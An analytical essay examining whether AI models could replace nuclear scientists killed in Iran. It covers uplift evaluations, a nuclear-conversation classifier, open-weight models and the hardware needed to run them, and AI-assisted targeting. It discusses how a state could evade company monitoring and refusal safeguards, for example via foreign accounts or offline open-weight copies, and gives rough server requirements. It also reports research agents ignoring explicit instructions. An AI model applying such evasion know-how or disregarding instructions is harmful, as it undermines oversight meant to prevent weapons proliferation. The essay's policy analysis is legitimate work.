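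The other differences make nuclear work harder. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and, for one task, test results within a day. They could also watch videos of people doing similar work. Iran's specialists would handle scarce and dangerous materials in secret, with few chances to try again and no public videos of the steps that matter most. A model trained on public text and images would therefore be less useful to them.

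*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The specialists gave informed opinions rather than measurements, and were divided in roughly this way. Several worried that AI could help malign actors with uranium enrichment, partly by making tacit knowledge more accessible. They also stressed how difficult it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

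### Leading people

AI can help least when the dead expert was mainly a leader. There is no good test of whether a model could run a secret organisation of frightened people, but AI agents have had trouble managing even their own work.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did not manage their work well enough to run a demanding project. They stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours left before the deadline, although they had read in their own reviews that the papers were not good enough. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek outside review and how long the papers could be.

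Better software will probably fix some of these faults, since budgets and deadlines are easy to track, but it can't supply a leader's authority or the staff's trust. If Hymans is right that management matters more than knowledge to a weapons programme, AI can replace little of what Iran lost when its most senior scientists were killed.

### Amazon's nuclear evaluation

Some AI companies test whether their models could help people obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. One of the largest such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, 135 of whom worked on a nuclear scenario. Some participants made plans with the model and others with ordinary internet search. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been made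 with the model.

The model gave no material help in the nuclear scenario. By the study's definition, help was material only if plans improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 26% of the nuclear cases, but the plans did not improve enough to meet this standard. The model gave material help only in the radiological scenario, which involved spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limits when the company retested it.

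This is mildly reassuring about terrorists, but it provides almost no information about Iran. The nuclear scenario covered acquiring and moving material, not building a weapon. Participants were allowed to have taken at most two courses in nuclear science, while the people who would replace Iran's dead scientists have spent years in the field.

Amazon deliberately chose non-experts for its test. According to Gupta and colleagues, the companies' safety policies mostly concern whether a model would help someone without expertise. That makes sense for a product with millions of users, most of whom know little about weapons. A state that has lost a dozen specialists but still has hundreds of physicists is in a very different position. A model that passed a test like Amazon's could still save those physicists a great deal of time, or it could add nothing to what they already know.

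### Replacing an expert or training a successor

AI can reduce the loss of expertise by doing some of the dead expert's tasks or by helping someone else learn them. It is often enough for AI to do calculations and literature searches, because nobody on the team needs to know the method as long as the answer is right. A person still has to acquire the skill for hands-on work and judgement, and AI can at best shorten the training.

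How much AI could shorten the training depends on which part takes longest. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought a newcomer needed five years. Suppose, as an invented example, that two of those years go on literature and methods of calculation and three on working with equipment and experienced colleagues. If AI halved the first part and did nothing for the second, the newcomer would be ready after four years. Even if AI made the first part instant, three years of training would remain.

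Those three years would also be harder to provide after a mass killing, because some of the experienced colleagues would be dead. AI might then make more difference than the example implies, if a newcomer could learn something from it that no surviving colleague could teach. The biology trial suggests that people can learn at least some practical skills without a teacher, though most participants could not complete the harder sequence.

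The fastest gains seem to come when AI works alongside people who are already experts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to three times as fast being unsurprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's evaluators guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

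The public can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, it contrasts sharply with the poor results of agents working alone. Anthropic's researchers can choose the question, notice when an answer looks wrong and have the agent try again. A team whose best people have been killed has fewer members who can do this.

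Anthropic is also a very favourable case for speeding up research with AI. It has enormous computing power and builds some of the best models, and its researchers can often test an idea on a computer within hours. A weapons project has to make things out of materials that are hard to work with, so faster calculation would speed up a smaller share of its work.

A closer comparison would be a nuclear weapons laboratory that used a language model to preserve what its retiring staff know. Their answers to repeated questions from the model might reveal the kind of knowledge that one designer in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study could not get into his textbook. To test this, the laboratory would have to compare newcomers who learned from the model with newcomers who had only the documents, and see which group made better decisions on problems new to both.

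Even a good result would apply only partly to Iran. A laboratory knows roughly when an expert will retire, so it can spend months interviewing him, and he can correct the model's mistakes afterwards. Iran can't interview scientists who died in air strikes, so it could do something similar only with the experts it still has, before they retire or Israel kills them too.

Relying on AI could also make successors worse at the work. Chandra and colleagues point out that some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers. Supervisors can no longer assign them in the usual way, because an agent can produce the answer for a few dollars. Students used to learn by working out the answer themselves, including from their mistakes. Shaw and colleagues also warn that people who overuse AI may lose skills they once had.

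The risk is larger for a secret programme than for a university, because an examiner or reviewer will usually notice if a student has let an agent do too much, but a small team that has lost its senior people may have nobody who would notice.

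## Could Iran get and use such AI?

Iran could use AI for weapons research in two ways. It could send questions to a model that an American company runs on its own computers, or it could download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy and run on their own machines. The companies' models are better, but the companies can refuse requests and see what users ask.

### Asking an American company's model

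The leading American AI companies do not offer their models in Iran. This restriction probably stops ordinary Iranians more reliably than it stops the government, which could use an account held by someone abroad. So it also matters whether companies notice what their users ask about.

Anthropic built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025. Agency staff first spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure setting. The agency then gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that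 labels conversations much as an email filter labels spam.

The agency had to protect secrets and the company had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on made-up prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

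Those three percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. The classifier wrongly flagged some people in real traffic who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them.

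The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But Anthropic described it at the time as an experimental addition that monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic.

The main weakness of any such filter against Iran is that it has to let ordinary science through. Most of what AI does well for physicists is mathematics, programming and finding papers, and a company can't block those without blocking students and reactor engineers too. A filter should work much better against an amateur who asks about bombs than against a government that employs hundreds of physicists.

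Fear of being watched may do more than the filter to stop Iran from using these models. A team's questions would show which problems it is stuck on, and an American company that noticed such a user could tell the US government. Iran might decide that no answer is worth the risk of exposing a secret programme, especially since Israel has already penetrated it several times.

### Downloading a model instead

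None of this applies once a developer has published a model's files. The developer can't see how people use the downloaded copies and can't take them back. Users can also retrain a model to refuse fewer requests.

The best open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI offers the model's files for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

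Kimi was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November, and the lag will grow until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but Iran couldn't use those either.

A lag of three or four months is very short compared with the five years that American weapons designers thought a newcomer needed, but it may be longer in practice. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports that Kimi scored 65.7% on a programming test. That is almost level with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two best agents in the physics tests by Chandra and colleagues. But in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, Kimi was the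 best open-weight model and only thirteenth overall, so standard tests may overstate its ability.

Iran also needs to get the files only once, because existing copies would still work even if China or the United States banned new releases.

The developer's last chance to limit an open-weight model is therefore before its release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured how well the model could write programs that exploit software flaws, and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the files. A company could try to reduce a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons in a similar way. It would be harder to justify removing the general physics and programming that a trained scientist would find most useful, because that would ruin the model for everyone else.

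### How much computing would Iran need?

Kimi is too big for a home computer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. It uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, which reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the computer still has to store them all.

A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed files would fill 18 such chips. The model would also need some working memory, but three standard servers with eight chips each should be enough for a small team. The servers would draw roughly 30 kilowatts, which one diesel generator can supply.

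Training such a model takes vastly more computing. By a common rule of thumb, training on a word takes about three times as much computing as producing one. If a developer trained a model on 30 trillion words (a guess, but a plausible one) and a long answer ran to 10,000 words, then the computing used for training could have produced about nine billion answers:

3 × 30,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 9,000,000,000

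A secret team would never ask close to nine billion questions. It might want many long answers, since AI agents can work on one problem for days. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent less than half of their $3,000 model budgets.

Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping Iran from building a leading model than at stopping it from running one. American export controls bar the sale of advanced AI chips to Iran. They would be a serious obstacle if Iran needed tens of thousands of chips, but two dozen is a small order for a state with long experience of buying banned equipment abroad. Iran does not publish how many advanced chips it has, but it could very likely find two dozen. It could also settle for a smaller and weaker model.

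### Iran's AI programme after the 2026 war

Iran's civil AI programme is in a worse position. Early on 6 April 2026 an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, widely considered the country's best technical university. In an open letter, the university's president (2026) said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. According to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, the data centre supported thousands of connected systems and research projects and was the core of Iran's national AI platform, which the government had unveiled in early 2025.

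The strike on Sharif doesn't show that AI was the target, because the building also ran a lot of the university's other computing. The university's president thinks the attackers wanted to hit symbols of Iran's progress, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. The attackers may have had other reasons. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian academic institutions. Sharif is also under American, European and British sanctions over accusations that it worked with military and nuclear bodies, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026).

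Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice president, responded that Iran's knowledge "is not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". But if the university really lost decades of data and had no copies elsewhere, the bombs did destroy some of that knowledge.

Data centres remained targets later in the year. According to an August CNN report carried by Egypt Independent (2026), Iran bombarded several of its neighbours' data centres and the United States attacked one of Iran's in response. By then, the two countries had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region. A large Iranian data centre would be difficult to hide or protect in another war.

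The weapons programme probably depends much less on such places. SPND would be reckless to put its most secret work on a national platform that thousands of other systems use. Three servers would fit in a basement, which an attacker would have to find before bombing it. Iran was short of electricity even before the 2026 war, but its government could keep a few machines running even if it couldn't power whole cities.

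Internet shutdowns matter even less to a team that has already downloaded a model, because it works without a connection. It just can't search the web for new papers while offline. Iran's government cut most of the country off from the global internet during the June 2025 war, and Middle East Eye reports that after the Sharif strike, students resumed classes over patchy connections.

The damage to universities could still hurt the weapons programme eventually. The programme would need people to set up the model, repair the servers and notice when the model's answers stop making sense, and Iran trains those people at universities like Sharif. But a small secret project needs only a few of them, and Iran already has plenty of graduates.

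### Public models and secret records

Even if Iran had a model and somewhere to run it, the model would lack most classified knowledge, because little of it is in public training data. Some secrets may have leaked into that data, but an Iranian scientist would have trouble telling a leaked fact from a plausible error. Iran would have to supply its own records for anything specific to its project.

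The obvious source is the archive of the Amad Plan, if any copies are left. Kimi can take in about a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one). If the 110,000 documents that Mossad stole averaged 500 tokens, the collection would be about 55 times that limit. The team would need software to pick out the relevant pages for each question, and if it picked the wrong ones, the answer could look just as convincing as one based on the right pages.

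A model that relied on old records would also be out of date, because the organised effort ended in 2003. If the few people who knew the most sensitive recent work were too afraid of leaks to write it down, there would be no record of it to give a model. Iran could ask its surviving experts to start recording what they know, but that would create new records that Israel could steal.

### Is a model safer than another recruit?

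Iran's weapons scientists have good reason to distrust foreign technology. Stuxnet reached centrifuges at Natanz even though their control computers were not connected to the internet. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in thousands of pagers before they were delivered to Hezbollah. An Iranian official who buys AI chips through a foreign middleman has to consider whether someone has tampered with them.

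Tampering with the model's files is a smaller worry. Somebody could in principle alter them so the model gave subtly wrong answers on certain subjects. But thousands of people around the world download the same files, and Iran could compare its copy with theirs. Sabotage by the developer would be much harder to find, though Moonshot has no obvious motive for it.

Even a sound model could slow the programme if the staff didn't trust it. They would check its calculations by hand or with other software, and after each failure they would have to consider sabotage along with ordinary mistakes.

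Recruiting people is dangerous too. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that any scientist who joins must fear that a colleague is an informant, because Israel offered rewards to informants during the June 2025 war. Bribes and threats to family wouldn't work on an AI running on an isolated computer.

How much safety Iran would gain depends on how many people the model replaced. Suppose each member of a secret team had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of becoming an informant in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 40 would then have a 55% chance of including at least one new informant that year, and a team of 30 would have a 45% chance. For any similar figure, replacing a quarter of the staff with AI would reduce the risk somewhat but leave it large.

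Such AI could also make each informant more dangerous. Secret programmes usually divide their work so that one informant can give away only one part. But a model is most useful when it can draw on everyone's records, and whoever looks after the machine it runs on could copy all of them. Iran could limit the damage by giving each group its own machine with only its own files, but then the model couldn't help fit the parts together, which the institute thinks only a few people knew how to do.

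A programme that had lost several specialists would probably accept a model on an isolated machine more readily than several strangers. It could test the model on old or unimportant problems before trusting it with anything secret.

### Two dead AI specialists

If AI could replace dead nuclear scientists, Israel might have a reason to kill the people who build or run it. Two deaths have raised the suspicion that Israel has done this, but the evidence is poor in both cases.

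Tajan Jari, an AI specialist, died during the June 2025 war. He was one of the eight dead whom Iranian media named but Israel did not. The Institute for Science and International Security says he may not have been a target, because the explosion that killed him was in a neighbouring building.

Ali Ehsanian died in Nice, France, in the spring of 2026. He had a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Sorbonne and worked on machine learning and wireless networks. He had worked with Iran's defence ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020, according to *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad* (Bar, 2026).

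Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) accuses Israel and presents the death as part of a long Israeli campaign against Iranian science. Ben Ari's *Mystery surrounds the death in France* (2026) points out that the Iranian state channel gave no details of how the AI pioneer died. The channel said that all the evidence pointed to Mossad, but also that the cause of death was still under investigation.

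Even the basic facts are unclear. Most reports date Ehsanian's death to 28 March, but Ben Ari writes that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, dated it to April. Press TV said that Ehsanian's family buried him nearly six weeks after he died, yet Iranian media reported the return of his body on 11 June, almost eleven weeks after 28 March. According to Bar, French police called the case unsolved and did not rule out murder, but made no public statement naming Ehsanian or confirming a murder investigation. French prosecutors have announced no charges or suspects.

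Baghaei himself linked the death to the murders of two other Iranians in France and spoke of racism as well as terrorism, so his ministry was apparently considering explanations other than Mossad. Israel has killed enough Iranian scientists to make the accusation believable, but those killings are not evidence about this death. If Israel did kill Ehsanian, it was more likely because of his work on wireless networks, which can be used in military communications and drone swarms, than because of any link to nuclear weapons.

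## Would AI make killing scientists less effective?

The argument that AI would weaken this way of stopping proliferation has four premises:

1. Killing scientists delays a weapons programme mainly by removing knowledge.
2. AI can supply that knowledge.
3. The state can use the AI in secret.
4. The programme is held back by a shortage of experts, not of nuclear material or political will.

If all four were completely true, killing scientists would achieve very little. If they are only partly true, AI would shorten the delay without removing it.

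Nobody seems to have argued in print for or against the idea that AI would make killing nuclear scientists less effective. Allison and Herzog come closest in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), where they write that AI "may soon substitute machine-generated expertise" for the skilled people a state needs to design and hide a bomb. They mention the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but not the scientists who died in the same war.

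### What the dead knew

Garner makes the best case that the killings worked by removing knowledge. Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he argues that perhaps a dozen people held Iran's knowledge of how to fit its weapon together. As far as he knows, no written record of it survived, and he expects Iran to need years to rebuild that knowledge.

One objection is that killings also remove managers and frighten recruits, and AI can't lead a programme or protect anyone. A defender of the argument could reply that fear harms a programme mainly by reducing its supply of experts, so a programme that needs fewer experts would be harmed less. That is a good answer about recruits, but it doesn't address the loss of managers. SPND's chairman, whom Israel killed in February 2026, probably mattered more for his authority than for any calculation he could do.

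A bigger problem is that the first two premises are in tension. If Garner is right that nobody wrote the knowledge down, the killings did great damage, but an AI has nothing to learn it from. Others think the knowledge is widely shared. *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025), from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that even assassinating scientists will not destroy the "latent knowledge that exists in the country". If so, AI could help Iranians use that knowledge, but the killings had not removed much of it.

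AI makes killing a scientist less effective only if he could do something that his colleagues couldn't, but that they could work out with AI's help from published science or surviving records. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the expertise lost there was of this kind.

Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace more and more of this expertise. In their worst case, leading models could rival whole teams of weapon designers within a few years, partly by making tacit knowledge easier to pass on. Companies could build such models without intending to, because models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general sell better. Allison and Herzog also concede that AI expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's.

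Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, are more sceptical. In a year-long study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they surveyed and interviewed weapons specialists and held an expert workshop. They sum up AI's near-term effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They also stress that AI depends on large amounts of relevant data, so it can't help directly with work that nobody has turned into data.

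This is less reassuring for Iran, which already has hundreds of physicists and mostly needs efficiency rather than the access that a country with no nuclear programme would need. Models have also improved a lot since the study came out in September 2025, although the tests of judgement and hands-on skill still give reasons for doubt.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whose work Allison and Herzog discuss, thinks states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is so widely used that most states already have people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations. Iran could certainly find people who can use a language model, but a secret team that can't carry out a test may not learn for years that the AI's advice was wrong,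 whereas a drone pilot sees at once whether he has hit something.

### Using AI in secret

The premise about secrecy has the fewest problems, because Iran could run a downloaded model on a few isolated machines. According to The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, Iran and its proxies already use open-weight models for warfare, repression and propaganda.

The main objection is that Israel is very good at hacking Iranian computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), a Washington Post report, quotes a senior Israeli military official: "Everything that can be breached we tried to breach." He said Israel had sometimes seen material from a database of the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence wing.

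An isolated machine avoids most of this, but somebody still has to carry records to it and take results away. The precautions would use up some of the time the AI saved.

### Is Iran short of experts?

It is doubtful that experts are what Iran lacks. The Israeli security think tank INSS (2025) judged that the June 2025 war had damaged Iran's capacity to make centrifuges but left its knowledge of how to make them intact. AI cannot replace the missing machines. Allison and Herzog accept this, writing that AI can speed up design quickly but that material and physics "impose hard stops".

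The strongest reason to think a shortage of experts could hold Iran back is that it already has uranium enriched to 60%, and INSS says it kept at least several hundred centrifuges. If Iran can recover the uranium and get enough centrifuges running, the material could be ready before the rest of the weapon, and experts would then be the shortage. Whether expertise is the bottleneck can therefore change within months, depending on what Iran recovers and what its enemies bomb.

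AI also can't make the decision to build a bomb, and former Israeli officials disagree about how close Iran's leaders are to making it. At the July 2026 conference covered in Ynetnews' *There's no single component* (2026), Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, said that the dominant voices in Iran now regard nuclear weapons as a necessity, but that it was not certain Iran would build them. Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said the strikes had not fundamentally changed Iran's motivation.

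AI might still affect whether a state decides to build a bomb. Allison and Herzog argue that states once put off by the difficulty may come to see a bomb as feasible. That is plausible for a state that has never tried, but after two wars, Iran's leaders probably worry less about the difficulty than about Israel finding out before they finish.

### The slack example with AI

The earlier invented example of slack shows how much a program's position on fissile material matters. In that example, weaponization needed 8 months and a killing added 6. If AI halved that delay, weaponization would take 11 months instead of 14.

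| Illustrative case | Bomb ready with no killing | After a killing, without AI | After a killing, with AI | Delay from the killing, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material a year away | 12 months | 14 months | 12 months | 2 months, then none |
| Material in hand | 8 months | 14 months | 11 months | 6 months, then 3 |

If AI recovers a share *f* of the lost time *L*, the delay is max(*M*, *W* + (1 − *f*)*L*) − max(*M*, *W*), where *M* is the time needed to get the material and *W* is the original time for weaponization. If the material is a year away and weaponization has 4 months of slack, recovering 2 of the 6 lost months removes the delay. If the material is already in hand, AI would have to recover all 6. AI can therefore offset the effect of a killing most easily when the killing would have caused little delay anyway.

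The example assumes that AI only helps the team make up for the killing, but a real team would probably use it for all its work. If AI also cut the original 8 months to 6, a team with material in hand would finish in 9 months despite the killing, 3 months later than if nobody had died. Comparing those 9 months with the 8 it would have needed with no killing and no AI would make the delay look like only 1 month.

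The example also assumes that the AI is right. Suppose that in one case out of four it misleads the team and adds another 4 months to the work. The team would usually finish weaponization in 11 months, before the material is ready in a year, so the bomb would not be delayed. In the bad case, weaponization would take 15 months and the bomb would be 3 months late. The halving is also a guess, and it probably overstates the AI's help if the dead scientist mainly contributed hands-on skill or judgement.

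### Smaller teams and frightened ones

AI might allow a programme to employ fewer people, which would give an attacker fewer to find. But losing any one of them would then do more damage. Suppose a team of 40 has two people for each essential skill, and AI lets it manage with 20, one for each skill. If an attack killed a quarter of the larger team at random, the chance of losing both people with a particular skill would be about 6% (10/40 × 9/39). If it killed a quarter of the smaller team, the chance of losing the only person with that skill would be 25%.

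Israel doesn't choose its targets at random, and one successful strike would be enough to remove a skill from the smaller team. A programme could instead keep all 40 people and use AI to spread skills among them, but it would then have as many people to recruit and hide as before.

AI could also change whom attackers target. If a programme uses AI to let junior staff do some of the work of senior specialists, attackers have more reason to kill junior staff. Israel already seemed to be targeting lower-ranking staff in 2026, though nobody has suggested that AI was the reason.

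This would make potential recruits more afraid to join a nuclear program, because they would be the ones in danger. A young physicist who can use AI to do a dead professor's calculations may still refuse if the work could get his family killed. Scientists in hiding might get more done with an AI model, since they would need to ask colleagues fewer questions. But someone would still have to go to the workshop, which an attacker can watch.

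### AI in the hands of the attacker

There is no public evidence that Iran has used AI to replace a dead scientist. Israeli officials have anonymously told reporters that Israel used AI to find people to kill.

Most of the evidence about the June 2025 attack comes from an anonymous intelligence officer who helped choose which people and sites to target. He said that Israel had used the latest AI since October 2024 to sift through large amounts of data, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025), which carries an Associated Press account. His job was to compile a list of Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time. A security official said that Mossad had also relied on spies to identify the top nuclear scientists. The reporters could not verify all of these claims.

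Human agents seem to have done much of the work of finding the scientists. ProPublica reports that Israeli operatives identified the scientists' bedrooms. AI may have helped Israel choose the scientists or learn their routines, but no public account shows that it was essential to killing any of them.

The evidence for 2026 is more detailed, but it concerns political and military leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a new, classified AI platform that searches hacked Iranian data for clues to leaders' movements. The data came from street cameras, payment systems and the central hubs through which Iran had routed its internet traffic so that it could shut the internet down. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli analyst of Iran who once served in military intelligence, said Israel had always had access to such data but previously could not process it. By late March, the Israeli military counted more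 than 250 senior officials killed since the opening attack. A senior Israeli defence official said hacked traffic cameras helped Israel locate Khamenei (Michigan Public, 2026).

The AI platform could also have helped to find SPND's chairman and former chairman, who died on the same day as Khamenei, though no report says that it did. The method seems applicable to scientists as well as politicians, since scientists also have bodyguards with phones and drive past cameras. Iran had restricted guards' phones after the June 2025 war, but an Israeli official called this only a temporary setback, because people check their phones as soon as their shift ends.

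AI tools for building dossiers on targets could matter more for successors than for the original scientists. Israel had decades to build its dossiers on the men it killed in 2025. If AI allows it to build one on an unknown engineer in months, he may be killed before he can use what he has learned. A programme gains little from training replacements faster if its enemy's ability to find them speeds up by the same factor.

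AI is less helpful for deciding whether someone is worth killing. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that an AI-enabled American system called Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. A system that finds scientists quickly could produce a long list of people whose deaths would not delay a bomb.

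Ariel Levite, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Israel has already turned assassination from an occasional necessity into a strategy. AI could strengthen that tendency because it makes killings easier to carry out, even if each one achieves less.

### Targets other than nuclear scientists

If AI began to replace dead experts, an attacker could attack the AI instead. Destroying a downloaded model would be nearly pointless, since Iran could keep copies anywhere. Destroying the programme's own records would do more damage, because a public model contains no information about that project. AI would therefore give Israel another reason to destroy archives and data centres, and Iran another reason to make copies.

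The staff who build AI are a less obvious target. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025), the American legal scholar Frazier treats the June 2025 killings as a warning that states may attack AI experts next. He points out that export controls protect advanced chips, while the experts are dangerously exposed. He is mainly worried about the people who build leading models, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on only about 200 researchers, roughly a quarter of whom had spent time at American institutions.

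Killing Iran's AI staff would probably cause less delay than killing weapons specialists, because Iran only needs people who can run a model, which is a much more common skill than inventing one. The developers of the best open-weight models would be hard to replace, but most of them live in China, where an Israeli assassination would be very reckless.

### Uranium, inspectors or chips?

If all four premises hold, killing scientists delays a weapons program less, and governments should focus more on controlling fissile material. AI can't produce uranium, and enrichment needs plants and machines that outsiders have some chance of detecting. Allison and Herzog note that weaponization can take place in small laboratories, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material. Garner thinks the killings worked, but he says accounting for Iran's buried uranium will ultimately take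 inspections. He wants sabotage and other pressure to create the conditions for them.

Allison and Herzog use a simple model to estimate how well improvements in detection could keep up with AI. It compares technologies that help states hide a bomb programme with those that help others find one. In the model, a state starts a secret attempt about once every twenty years. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within ten years.

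| Pace of technologies that help proliferators | Detection improves at its usual pace | Detection gets large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubling about every two years | 23% | 12% |
| Doubling every seven months | 33% | 32% |

In a version where more states try to build a bomb once hiding the work looks easy, the figure for the fastest case rises to 76%, or 59% with the upgrades. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments should invest in detection early, but if AI improves fast enough, they will also have to control the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

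They chose many of these numbers because they seemed plausible, and they say the model is not a forecast. The seven-month case is based on how fast some AI abilities were doubling in 2025. METR's measure of software tasks now doubles in about half that time, but that does not mean bomb programmes are becoming harder to detect at the same speed. The general lesson about early detection seems sound, though hard to apply to Iran while inspectors are not in the country.

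Controlling the technology would mean limiting access to models and chips. Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than forty countries on exports of arms and sensitive technology, to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work. China, which produces the best of these models, is not a member. Such controls might keep Iran from getting better models in future, but it can already download and run existing ones, so controls are not a reliable way to preserve the effect of the killings.

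If AI adds little, the killings keep whatever effect they had, and the surviving experts remain valuable. Garner suggests persuading them to defect, since people hiding from assassins may welcome a chance to leave. Agahi similarly concludes from the former Soviet Union that non-proliferation policy has to give weapons scientists somewhere else to use their skills. Defection also has an advantage if AI proves useful, because it deprives the programme of the scientist's judgement and hands-on skill, which AI is worst at replacing, and he can tell his new hosts what the programme still can't do.

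Governments that think political will is the main constraint should care most about Iran's reasons for wanting a bomb. Bajema and Zarka argue that intent remains decisive and that national and international policies can influence it. An agreement that offered Iran some security in return for inspections would address both Iran's intent and its nuclear material, and would not depend on how good AI becomes. Killings work against such an agreement if they make a country want nuclear weapons more, as political scientists writing for Georgia Tech suggest.

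The same reasoning can lead to a much more violent policy. Al Majalla suggests that if Israel cannot eliminate the know-how, it may conclude it must eliminate the regime that could use it. The 2026 war gives little reason to think this would work. A month after Khamenei's death, senior Israeli officials described Iran's government as battered but stable, and more militant subordinates had often replaced the leaders Israel killed.
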